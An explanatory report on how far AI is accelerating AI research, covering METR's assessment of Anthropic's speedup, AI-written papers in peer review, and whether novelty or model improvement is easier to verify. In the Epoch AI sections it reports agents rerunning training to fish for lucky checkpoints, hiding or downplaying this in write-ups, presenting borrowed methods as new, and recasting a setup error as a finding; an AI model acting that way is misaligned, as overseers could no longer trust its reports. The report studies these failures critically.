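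Researchers' own estimates don't settle how large the speedup is. In informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, some staff put it as high as 12 times. METR gave these answers little weight because people had thought about them only briefly. METR (2026) also objected to the small sample, wording and coarse answer options of an earlier staff survey about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Anthropic had counted one missing answer in that survey as a "no". METR's earlier research had found that people are bad at estimating AI's effect on their own work.

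### The speed of progress on Anthropic's index

A lab's capability index doesn't rely on opinions, because it measures the models that the work produces. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data, including scores for unreleased models. Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies, but they give it access to models and free use of them.

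METR compared the growth in AECI scores since October 2025 with the earlier trend. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, report these estimates:

| Basis of the estimate | New pace relative to the old |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
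| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its old pace, making almost two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within the main analysis. The wider range shows that the choice of method matters about as much as noise in the scores, and its lower end would mean almost no acceleration. Anthropic's own estimates earlier in the year were just as sensitive to the assumed turning point.

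The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes two explanations METR considers possible. Anthropic's index may have understated the progress of its earlier models, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. METR also warned that Anthropic may have tuned its recent models to benchmarks, which would inflate the main estimate.

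Timing may explain part of the gap. Epoch AI found that after September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, the best scores in the industry rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. This training uses reinforcement learning to have models practise working through problems step by step. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread of short posts, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no acceleration at the time but had a similar one in late 2025. The blogger suggests that Anthropic may simply have got the benefits of large-scale reasoning training a year later.

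This is a serious objection to crediting AI agents with the whole speedup. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so a lab can evidently double its pace without them. METR partly agrees, since it thinks other causes probably contributed more than AI assistance in late 2025. But it studied the process at Anthropic as well as the scores, and estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

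Taken literally, the 80% means that if the pace has doubled, AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, and Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times the old pace without it. METR calls this estimate very uncertain. METR had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. With public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress was otherwise no faster than before.

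dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump combined with a moderate acceleration fits it quite well. On this reading, the slope after Mythos is 1.63 times as steep as before. The faster trend on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, which at 1.9 times the old pace puts the old trend at about 15. A slope 1.63 times as steep would add about 25 points in a year, and a jump of 4 points would supply the rest. The two readings differ more about the future than about the past year, because a jump doesn't repeat itself every year.

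All of these estimates describe tasks whose answers a benchmark can check. In a study of the earlier acceleration across the industry, Epoch AI warned that work that is harder to verify may not have sped up as much. AI could double a lab's rate of progress on its index while doing less for abilities that the index misses. Those abilities include choosing a good problem, which is especially important in research.

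The published index scores are only part of the evidence behind METR's judgment, and outsiders can't examine much of the rest. METR's agreement with Anthropic let the company remove anything that wasn't public, though METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether a conclusion depended on it. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

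Anthropic had described the same acceleration more cautiously in August, when its public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup might plausibly have passed 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

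The factor of 2 matters in practice because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Anthropic told investors in the autumn that it might reach the threshold imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has. METR's estimate supports that view, but its uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times includes values on both sides of the threshold.

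## What have automated systems achieved against peer review?

AI systems have written papers that human reviewers scored highly enough to accept, first at a conference workshop and then at a main conference. It is less clear whether these systems do original research, because a paper can pass review even if its idea is weak or someone else's. Most of the evidence comes from machine learning. In mathematics, by contrast, AI has solved famous open problems.

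### How The AI Scientist writes a paper

The best-documented system is The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI built with university researchers in Britain and Canada. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, Nature, 2026) describes two versions of it. One extends working code that people supply. The other writes its code from scratch and produced the papers that went to human reviewers.

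The system first proposes ideas, each with a problem, a method and an expected result. It then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and drops any idea that seems too similar to published work. The version that starts from supplied code also rates its ideas from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility.

The system then runs experiments in four stages. It gets a simple version working, tunes its settings, runs the main experiments, and finishes with ablations. Within each stage, it grows a tree of programs. A language model writes an experiment and runs it. If the program crashes, the system labels it buggy and may try to repair it later. If the program runs, another model checks its graphs for faults such as missing labels. The system then chooses several programs to develop in parallel, usually those a language model rates most promising. At the end of the stage,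 a model picks the best program as the starting point for the next. Some branches only repeat an experiment with new random seeds, so that the paper can report how much the results vary.

Finally, the system writes the paper from its saved results, searches for earlier work to cite, and checks that each caption matches its figure. The whole process takes from several hours to a little over 15 hours.

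This resembles the search loop that improved Karpathy's training code, but its selection criterion is less reliable. Karpathy's agent kept an edit if the loss fell, whereas The AI Scientist uses language models to judge whether an idea is new and which experiment deserves more work. If they misjudge the idea at the start, later steps are unlikely to correct the mistake.

### Three papers at a workshop

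The team submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025 called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which collects cases where deep learning falls short of expectations. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, with lower standards for acceptance. The organisers had agreed to the test. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones.

One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold and higher than about 55% of submissions. The other two fell short. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had promised in advance. The organisers told the team that they would very probably have accepted it, but Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) adds that they never gave it their own final review and could in theory have rejected it.

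The successful paper reported a negative result. The system had tried a new way of training networks to combine familiar elements in unfamiliar ways, and the method ran into obstacles. The workshop wanted such results, and Sakana AI rightly points out that science needs somewhere to publish them. But the paper met a mild form of the novelty criterion without giving labs anything to adopt.

The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions. If each of three papers has an independent 70% chance, the chance that at least one gets in is

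1 − 0.3³ = 0.973

So three ordinary submissions would do at least as well as The AI Scientist about 97% of the time, and would average 2.1 acceptances instead of one. A much weaker system, with a 20% chance of acceptance per paper, would still get at least one of three accepted 49% of the time. Three papers are too few to tell a strong system from a weak one, because the 95% interval for The AI Scientist's underlying success rate runs from under 1% to about 91%.

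The result shows that an AI system can produce a paper that passes review at this level, which was open to doubt before the test. It doesn't show how often the system succeeds, or that its papers are as good as the average human submission.

Human selection makes the success rate even harder to estimate. People picked the most promising work at each stage, although they didn't edit any of it. According to Lu and colleagues, they chose the final three papers for their fit with the workshop's topic, for code that ran and did what the paper described, and for correct formatting. In an earlier account, Sakana AI said the team submitted what it thought were the top three papers, considering quality and diversity.

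Lu and colleagues reply that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three papers along with others, at a higher total cost. That is true, but somebody would still have had to find the good ones. Suppose one in ten of the system's papers is good enough for the workshop. Three papers chosen at random would include at least one good one 27% of the time. If the system writes 20 papers and people can recognise the best three, the chance rises to 88%. The system is no better at research in the second case, but people have done part of the work that reviewers normally do.

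The team also reviewed the three papers by the standards of the main ICLR conference, which accepted 32% of submissions that year. It concluded that one was good enough for a workshop and none for the main conference. One paper made the basic error of crediting the LSTM to a textbook author in 2016 instead of to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who invented it in 1997. Lu and colleagues also list undeveloped ideas, faulty implementations of the main idea, and duplicate figures.

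### What an automated reviewer's score proves

Human reviewers can't read thousands of machine-written papers, so the team built an Automated Reviewer. A language model reviews each paper five times under the NeurIPS guidelines, then acts as area chair and makes one decision based on the five reviews.

Lu and colleagues tested their automated reviewer by comparing its decisions on ICLR papers with the conference's decisions. To measure how well human reviewers agree with one another, they used the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees reviewed the same papers.

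| | Accepts a paper the conference rejected | Rejects a paper the conference accepted | Balanced accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 17% | 52% | 66% | 0.49 |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 45% | 17% | 69% | 0.62 |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 52% | 17% | 66% | 0.67 |

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the two kinds of mistake:

balanced accuracy = 1 − (share of rejected papers it accepts + share of accepted papers it rejects) / 2

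By this measure, the Automated Reviewer agrees with conference decisions about as well as a second human committee does. The 2025 row is the fairer test, because the model could have seen the earlier decisions in its training data. Despite equal balanced accuracy, the two make opposite errors. The human committee rejected many papers that the other committee accepted, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that the conference had rejected.

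The Automated Reviewer's apparent advantage over the human committee on the F1 score comes mostly from the choice of papers. F1 combines the share of recommended papers that were accepted with the share of accepted papers that were recommended. It tends to be higher when a larger share of the test set was accepted, and that share was larger in the ICLR sets than in the NeurIPS one. Random guesses scored 0.47 and 0.48 on the ICLR papers, almost the same as the human committee's 0.49 at NeurIPS. If about 26% of the papers had been accepted, as in the NeurIPS experiment without the withdrawn papers, the Automated Reviewer's error rates would give an F1 of 0.53 for the earlier years and 0.50 for 2025. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact because the two conferences had different submissions, and say that no better data exist.

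A lenient reviewer is especially poor at judging a system that writes many weak papers. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 machine-written papers were good enough to get into a main conference. At the 2025 error rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 42 of those 50 and 494 of the other 950. Only 8% of the papers it accepted would be good enough, compared with 5% of all 1,000, so its acceptance would be very weak evidence of a paper's quality.

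The reviewer may still be useful for comparing averages. Lu and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models earned higher scores, with release date accounting for about half of the variation. Scores also rose when the system had the computing power to try more experiments, though the averages in that test stayed at or below 4 out of 10. Sakana AI calls the trend across models a "scaling law" and expects much more capable versions to follow.

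Newer models very probably write better papers, since they are better at programming and make fewer errors, but it is hard to tell from these scores how much better the papers are. Lu and colleagues checked the reviewer against papers by people, whose clear writing and tidy experiments often go with careful thought. A language model can write clearly without that thought, so some of the rise in scores may reflect better presentation. To find out, human experts would have to score papers from old and new models, to see whether their scores rose as much as the reviewer's.

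The AAAI conference gave an AI review to each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). In a survey, authors and committee members preferred these reviews to human ones for their technical accuracy and suggestions for further research. Such reviews can be valuable, but a reviewer that is good at finding errors can still be too generous in judging whether an idea is worth publishing.

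### Beyond the workshop

Another company passed a harder test within weeks. In May 2025, the start-up Intology announced that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi for the main proceedings. The paper presented a method for getting chatbots to break their safety rules over the course of a conversation. People checked the results, made the figures and corrected the citation formatting.

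The ACL acceptance is the stronger result because ACL's main programme is far more selective than the ICLR workshop. But it is a single acceptance, and two committees at such a conference can easily disagree about the same paper. Firms also announce acceptances more readily than rejections. Measuring a success rate would require submitting a fixed number of a system's papers, chosen without human help, and reporting every outcome.

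Stanford researchers organised Agents4Science, an online conference, in October 2025. Authors had to list an AI system as first author and explain how much people had contributed. AI systems reviewed the papers first, and human experts then judged the leading ones. The conference accepted 48 of well over 200 submissions. These papers give researchers a public collection of machine-written work to study, but their acceptance doesn't show that they would have passed ordinary review, since AI reviewers did most of the screening.

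### Ideas before and after the experiments

Reviewers judge a paper's idea, experiments, writing and citations together, so their verdicts don't show which of these an AI system does well. To study ideas separately, Si, Yang and Hashimoto at Stanford paid 49 specialists to write research proposals and had an AI system write proposals on the same topics (*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, 2024).

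*When LLMs Propose Research Ideas*, a summary of the study, describes how the researchers made the comparison fair. A language model rewrote the human proposals in a standard style so that nobody could recognise them by their prose, and the researchers checked that the content had not changed. Then 79 reviewers scored 49 human proposals, 49 AI proposals that an AI had ranked highest, and 49 AI proposals that one of the researchers had ranked highest. Each proposal got two to four reviews.

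The reviewers rated the AI proposals as more novel than the human ones. On a scale of 1 to 10, the proposals that AI had both written and ranked averaged 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human proposals. The AI proposals scored slightly lower on feasibility. The human proposals may not have been the writers' best ideas, since most writers came up with an idea for the study instead of submitting one they were saving for a paper.

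The AI system also repeated itself, and only about 200 of its 4,000 short ideas were distinct. If ideas keep recurring, generating ten times as many won't produce ten times as many distinct ones. The models of the time were also unreliable at judging proposals, so they couldn't be trusted to find the best of the 200.

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang then randomly assigned AI and human proposals to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper on the results. New reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on novelty, excitement, expected effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

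Random assignment rules out the possibility that better researchers chose the human ideas. The scores probably dropped because reviewers of a proposal have to imagine the results, while reviewers of a paper can see whether the method beat a sensible alternative and what resources it needed. A strange idea can also seem less original once someone has tested it. Both studies used models from 2024, so they are weak evidence about the quality of ideas from current models. The drop does show that judging ideas by reading them, the easiest kind of test, favoured the AI ideas more than the results later justified.

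### Novel to the reviewer, but not new

An idea can also seem original because the reader hasn't seen the source. In *All That Glitters Is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the origins of 50 AI-written research documents. The experts concluded that 24% either borrowed heavily from an existing paper or paraphrased its method step by step. The source papers' authors confirmed these cases. The documents didn't credit the originals, and automated plagiarism detectors missed the copying because they look mainly for shared wording.

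Gupta and Pruthi's experts set out to find a source for each proposal, whereas an ordinary reviewer with several papers to read may search only if something looks familiar. This could explain why proposals from similar systems earned high marks for novelty in one study and looked copied in another. It also shows the limits of The AI Scientist's own novelty check, because a database search can find a paper that uses the same terms, but a language model can easily describe the same method in other terms.

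The copying need not be deliberate, since a model trained on millions of papers may reproduce a method without any record of its source. A reviewer who finds the original will reject the paper either way.

More recent models have had similar problems in a test that measured both improvement and originality. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that they had never seen. The paper's method, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of chip time, a strong existing method to beat, and no access to the internet. Epoch AI scored each result as a share of the human method's gain:

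share = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

Sol reached 35% on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and the part that counted reached only 15% at equal training time. Even this gain seemed to come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's technique gave no improvement.

Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest results, which is the same error a researcher makes by trying random seeds until the new method wins. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", yet mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Both agents described their methods at length as if the methods were new, although the agents' reasoning showed that they had built on existing work.

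Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention the paper, although it had searched the starting code for the name "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad results. Neither model reproduced the human result despite probably having seen the method, which suggests that models still have difficulty implementing ideas as well as coming up with them.

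This comparison is with a single paper, which people considered worth publishing and Epoch AI considered worth copying. Most published methods would be easier to match, since many of them gain little when retested. Owen and Bye also say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. The misleading write-ups may be the more lasting concern, because a conference reviewer would have seen the write-up but not the agent's reasoning.

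Epoch AI has also tested models on its own daily work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises the October round, in which the two best models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its staff. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Such a finding could look new and interesting in a paper, and a reviewer who didn't check the settings might well believe it.

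The next round added Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the staff standard. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would make them poor judges of their own papers.

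### Have public discoveries sped up?

If AI systems were producing a lot of original work, that work might show up in the total number of discoveries, whoever gets the credit. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looks for this effect in public records up to August 2026. METR counts any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, which is close to the novelty criterion but doesn't involve reviewers. METR had agents collect and analyse the data, and warns that mistakes probably remain.

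The clearest acceleration is in the discovery of software vulnerabilities. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 in just over seven months of 2026. AI demonstrably found 18 of the 39. The counts rose less for severe flaws, and much less for flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

Mathematics has probably accelerated too, but METR found this harder to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main preprint server rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. More papers doesn't necessarily mean more knowledge, so METR also looked at old lists of open problems. AI had helped to solve three of the listed problems that year, which METR considered weak evidence because the lists are short and solutions are rare.

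METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms across seven records, though AI had contributed to some of the training records. The seven included the time needed to train a small language model, the strength of the chess program Stockfish, and the best known bound on the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices. Since then, in October, OpenAI has published an AI-generated method that lowered the matrix-multiplication exponent from about 2.37 to 2.25. Six earlier improvements since 2010 had together lowered it by only 0.0024.

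METR offers several explanations for the differences. People may have spent much more on AI to search for vulnerabilities, or the models may be better suited to that work. Some records are also easier to keep than others. Frontier labs may also keep their best algorithms secret. Public records would then show the least progress where the labs have the most reason to use AI.

Brand (2026) reports in *Where is the acceleration of science?* that the number of papers has grown fastest in artificial intelligence, where titles and abstracts have also become more alike since late 2022. The papers don't seem to contain more results, as measured by counts of figures, tables or theorems. Output per author has risen, but mostly because papers have more authors. The results could still be better, since one theorem can matter more than many others, but these findings suggest that the growth in papers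 overstates the growth in research.

### Rules for a flood of papers

Conferences have to review the additional papers whatever they contain. According to the organisers of STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, ICLR received about 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 for 2026. To get as many reviews per paper as before, ICLR will need around 230,000 reviews, three times the 76,139 it collected for 2026.

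Deliberate abuse could make this worse. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026), a position paper, warns that agents can now produce thousands of plausible papers cheaply, and cites an estimate of $15 per paper for The AI Scientist. Suppose a conference always accepts 25% of its submissions. If it receives 10,000 genuine papers, it accepts 2,500. If someone adds 4,000 worthless ones, it accepts 3,500. If reviewers reject all the worthless ones, the acceptance rate for genuine papers rises to 35%. The fakes would cost about $60,000, and the scheme would work even if none were accepted. A conference could prevent this by accepting every paper that meets a fixed standard, instead of a fixed percentage, but it would still have to review the fakes.

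Some conferences have stopped banning AI-generated text. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, banned it in 2026. For 2027 it will allow such text if authors disclose it and take full responsibility (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*), but an AI system still can't be an author.

STOC goes further, because its organisers see a problem that disclosure doesn't solve. They say AI has made it much easier for authors to write papers that settle important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them. Such a paper could be correct and new, and so fully meet the novelty criterion, but its authors couldn't answer questions at the conference or say what to study next.

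For 2027, STOC therefore requires human authors who sign their names, limits each to five submissions, and posts every paper publicly. Authors and reviewers may both use AI if they disclose it. A listed author must also appear on screen in a recorded talk of 20 to 30 minutes, presenting the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the relation to earlier work. AI may help prepare the slides. Reviewers don't have to watch the talk, but they may reject a paper for a poor one without considering the paper's technical merits.

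With this rule, peer review also requires somebody to understand the result. The video is imperfect evidence of understanding because an author could rehearse a talk that an AI system wrote. It may also count against good researchers who present badly. The organisers describe all the rules as experiments. The limit of five papers can't stop growth in submissions from new authors. STOC had about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027. Its public list has 1,665.

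## Which criterion is easier to check automated work against?

The improvement criterion is easier to check when the test is whether a change raises a fixed score on a small model. A program can run that test thousands of times, while every paper review takes experts' time. But a lab wants to know whether the change improves its next full-size model, which is much harder to check. In mathematics, novelty can be the easier criterion, because a computer can check a solution to a famous open problem.

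| | Small ablation | Peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one check | About $600 of computing for a run like Hugging Face's | A few hours from each of three or four experts |
| Delay | Five minutes to a few days | Six weeks or more |
| Noise | High for one run, but more runs reduce it | High, and conferences rarely repeat a review |
| Fit with the real aim | Good for the small model, uncertain for the full-size one | Reviewers judge novelty directly, but can miss errors and earlier work |
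| Resistance to gaming | Poor if an agent can see the scoring code, better with hidden tests | Poor against mass submission and disguised copying |

Testing for model improvement with one ablation run costs about as much as having experts review a paper for novelty. One of Hugging Face's ablation runs took about 288 chip-hours, or $576 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Four experts who each spent four hours on a paper would cost $800 at an assumed $50 an hour, if the conference paid them. A careful ablation, with four runs per arm, would cost about $4,600, while a five-minute run in Karpathy's autoresearch would cost 17 cents at the same chip price. Model improvement is easier to check at scale, because a lab with money can rent more chips, whereas a conference can't quickly find more people who know the subject.

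A single ablation can be as noisy as a review. In the invented lab, one proposal in ten lowered the loss by 0.48% and the rest did nothing. Real differences between proposals would account for about 21% of the variation in measured gains with one run per arm, and 51% with four. At NeurIPS in 2014, the quality that reviewers agreed on accounted for 50% of the variation in scores with one reviewer and 75% with three.

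The lab's noise level is made up, but real experiments can be very noisy too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with different random seeds. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, scores would be expected to vary by 3.4 points either way, but these varied about twice as much. Scores can also vary when the model stays the same, because a language model picks its words partly at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each and found that scores on a 30-question mathematics test varied by up to 15%.

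The main advantage of measuring model improvement is that random errors in separate runs are independent, so a lab can average more runs to make its estimate as precise as its budget allows. Reviewers judging novelty often share the same training and tastes, and adding more of them doesn't remove the errors they have in common.

### Wei's five conditions

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argued that AI learns fastest on tasks whose solutions are much easier to check than to find. A sudoku, for example, takes a while to solve but only a moment to check. By contrast, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that how easily AI can be trained to do a task is proportional to how easily people or programs can verify the result. He gives five conditions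 that make a task verifiable, and ablations meet them better than reviews do.

Automated work is easier to check when everyone agrees on which solutions are good. Model improvement meets this condition better than publishable novelty does, since reviewers often disagree about whether a paper is good. Researchers looking at an ablation will agree on which loss is lower, though they may not agree that loss is the right thing to measure.

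*Speed.* A check should take a few seconds. Neither test is that fast, but a five-minute training run comes far closer than a review.

Automated work is easier to check when many solutions can be checked at once. To test for model improvement, a lab can run as many ablations in parallel as its chips allow. Reviewers judging novelty also work in parallel, but no single research group could order a thousand reviews for its own use.

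The check should have low noise, so that its result follows the quality of the solution as closely as possible. More runs reduce the effect of luck, but they don't help if a small model is a poor guide to a large one.

The check should give a continuous reward, ranking many solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Loss does this very well. A reviewer's score is much coarser, but the reviewer also explains what is wrong with the paper, which a loss can't show.

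Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and AI has solved most of them so far. He also notes that a benchmark that failed any of the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. Few popular benchmarks are therefore hard to verify, so the history of popular benchmarks can't show how much more slowly AI would have learned hard-to-verify tasks. The law is plausible mainly because a model can't learn from an attempt until something has judged it.

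People can also make a task easier to verify by preparing a way to check it in advance. Anyone can mark a mathematics competition with an answer key, and a good set of tests can check a program without anyone reading the code. Anthropic did this when it wrote a scoring rule for the question of whether weak models can supervise strong ones.

Wei's main example is Google's AlphaEvolve. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. The search can exploit every peculiarity of that problem because the answer doesn't have to work for any other. By contrast, a lab that experiments on a small model wants a change that also works in a larger one.

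### The luckiest of 1,000 changes

Suppose an automated system tests 1,000 changes to a training recipe, and none of them has any effect. Every measured gain is then luck. If the errors follow a bell curve, a particular useless change has a chance of about 0.069% of looking at least 3.2 standard errors better than nothing. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.00069)^1000 ≈ 0.50

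The best result will therefore average about 3.2 standard errors and exceed that about half the time. A researcher who saw only that result would probably take it for a real gain.

In the invented lab, the standard error with one run per arm was 0.28% of the loss. The useless change with the luckiest result would appear to lower the loss by about 0.9%, nearly twice the real effect of the good learning-rate schedule. The lab would credit that useless change with a compute multiplier of about 1.2.

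The lab can expose the mistake by training both versions again with new random seeds. In the rerun, the expected gain is zero, and the change has only a 2.3% chance of looking at least two standard errors better. The rerun adds one comparison to the 1,000 the lab has already made, an increase of 0.1%.

If the lab averaged the two results instead of using only the new one, the expected gain would be 1.6 times the original standard error. The standard error of the average is 0.71 times the original, so the useless change would still appear to be about 2.3 standard errors above zero.

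A rerun can expose a lucky result but not cheating, because a change that exploits a flaw in the test will exploit it again. It also won't expose a method fitted too closely to the test data. To detect such overfitting, the lab needs data that played no part in the search. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) gave Claude-based research agents access to the validation data used to compare versions during the search, and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on data the agents had not used.

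Without that access and instruction, the agents made real progress. The paper's explanation is that the winning method usually consists of a few familiar choices, such as an optimiser and a learning-rate schedule, and has a short description. If b bits are enough to describe the method, it is one of at most 2^b possibilities, however many trials the agent ran. If all these possibilities were useless, the best would on average look better than nothing by at most

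√(2 × ln 2^b) standard errors

This is 3.7 for a 10-bit description and 11.8 for a 100-bit one. A short recipe can hold little information about the peculiarities of a particular test.

*Scientist World* (2026) also supports the claim that small experiments with a fixed score are easy to check. In its research environments, AI agents try to beat a published method and get their final score on hidden test data. A gain during the search became a loss on the hidden data in only 8% of runs in which agents improved the existing method and 5% of runs in which they designed a new one. The rank correlations between search scores and hidden scores were 0.57 and 0.69, so the hidden test is still needed to choose the best of several good methods.

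*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) sets stricter conditions for trusting such gains. A single run must find several improvements, and every version must have the same budget. The gains must also carry over to new tasks, and the baseline must be a strong human-developed system. For small experiments, a lab can meet all these conditions by paying for more computing.

Mass submission to a conference exploits luck in the same way. Suppose a system submits 1,000 papers with nothing new in them, and each has a 5% chance of acceptance. About 50 will get in. If a second committee reviewed those 50 independently, it would accept only 2 or 3.

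This remedy would burden a conference much more than a rerun burdens a lab. The organisers don't know which papers are worthless, so they would have to review every accepted paper again. They would also lose many good ones. In an experiment at NeurIPS in 2021, two committees reviewed the same papers. Each accepted about 23% of them, but only 11% passed both. In the invented lab, by contrast, four fresh runs per arm would keep about nine in ten of the real gains.

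The second committee might also repeat the first one's mistakes. If a paper describes an old idea in new words, both committees may fail to recognise it. An automated reviewer could make a second review easy to obtain, but the one built for The AI Scientist accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected.

The incentives also differ. A lab pays for its own 1,000 ablations and loses money if it adopts a useless change. Someone who mass-submits papers gets the reviews for free, can advertise the acceptances, and can send the rejected papers to another conference.

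### From a high score to a better model

Rerunning an experiment on a small model can confirm that a change improves that model, but not that it will improve a larger one. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent developed image classifiers, first with 5.8 million weights and later with 22 million. Turning off mixup, which trains the model on blends of two images, raised accuracy by 0.68 percentage points in the smaller model, but turning it on raised accuracy by 0.77 points in the larger one. The agent carried its old settings over to the larger model and tested them again only after a person prompted it.

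The number of image categories also rose from 10 to 100, so size may not explain the reversal. The paper suggests that blended images help more when there are more categories. Either way, the agent relied on a result after the conditions had changed. The paper recommends recording the conditions under which each finding held and retesting the most important findings when those conditions change.

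A frontier lab can't follow this advice at full size, because it can't afford to repeat a main training run that takes months. Checking whether a change improves the full-size model, which matters most to the lab, is therefore slower and far more expensive than checking whether the work is novel.

An automatic score can miss part of the goal. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested this on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' own tests, which it had not seen, in 38% of its attempts. METR then read 15 of its submissions and judged none of them ready to add to the projects.

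Four of those 15 submissions passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, while the original developers took an average of 1.3 hours to do the whole task, so the agent's work was useful but unfinished. The sample was tiny, though, and METR's staff judged the code without consulting the projects' developers.

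METR (2026) addressed both problems in a follow-up. Four maintainers of three well-known software projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote them. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68%. METR therefore counted a 34% approval rate for AI as 50% of the human level. Even after adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests.

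The maintainers, like conference committees, often disagreed with earlier human decisions, but they also noticed faults that the tests couldn't detect. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can respond to comments and try again. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better. The gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers still matters for a lab, because its engineers have to maintain the code behind every improvement they adopt, and an ablation doesn't measure how hard that will be.

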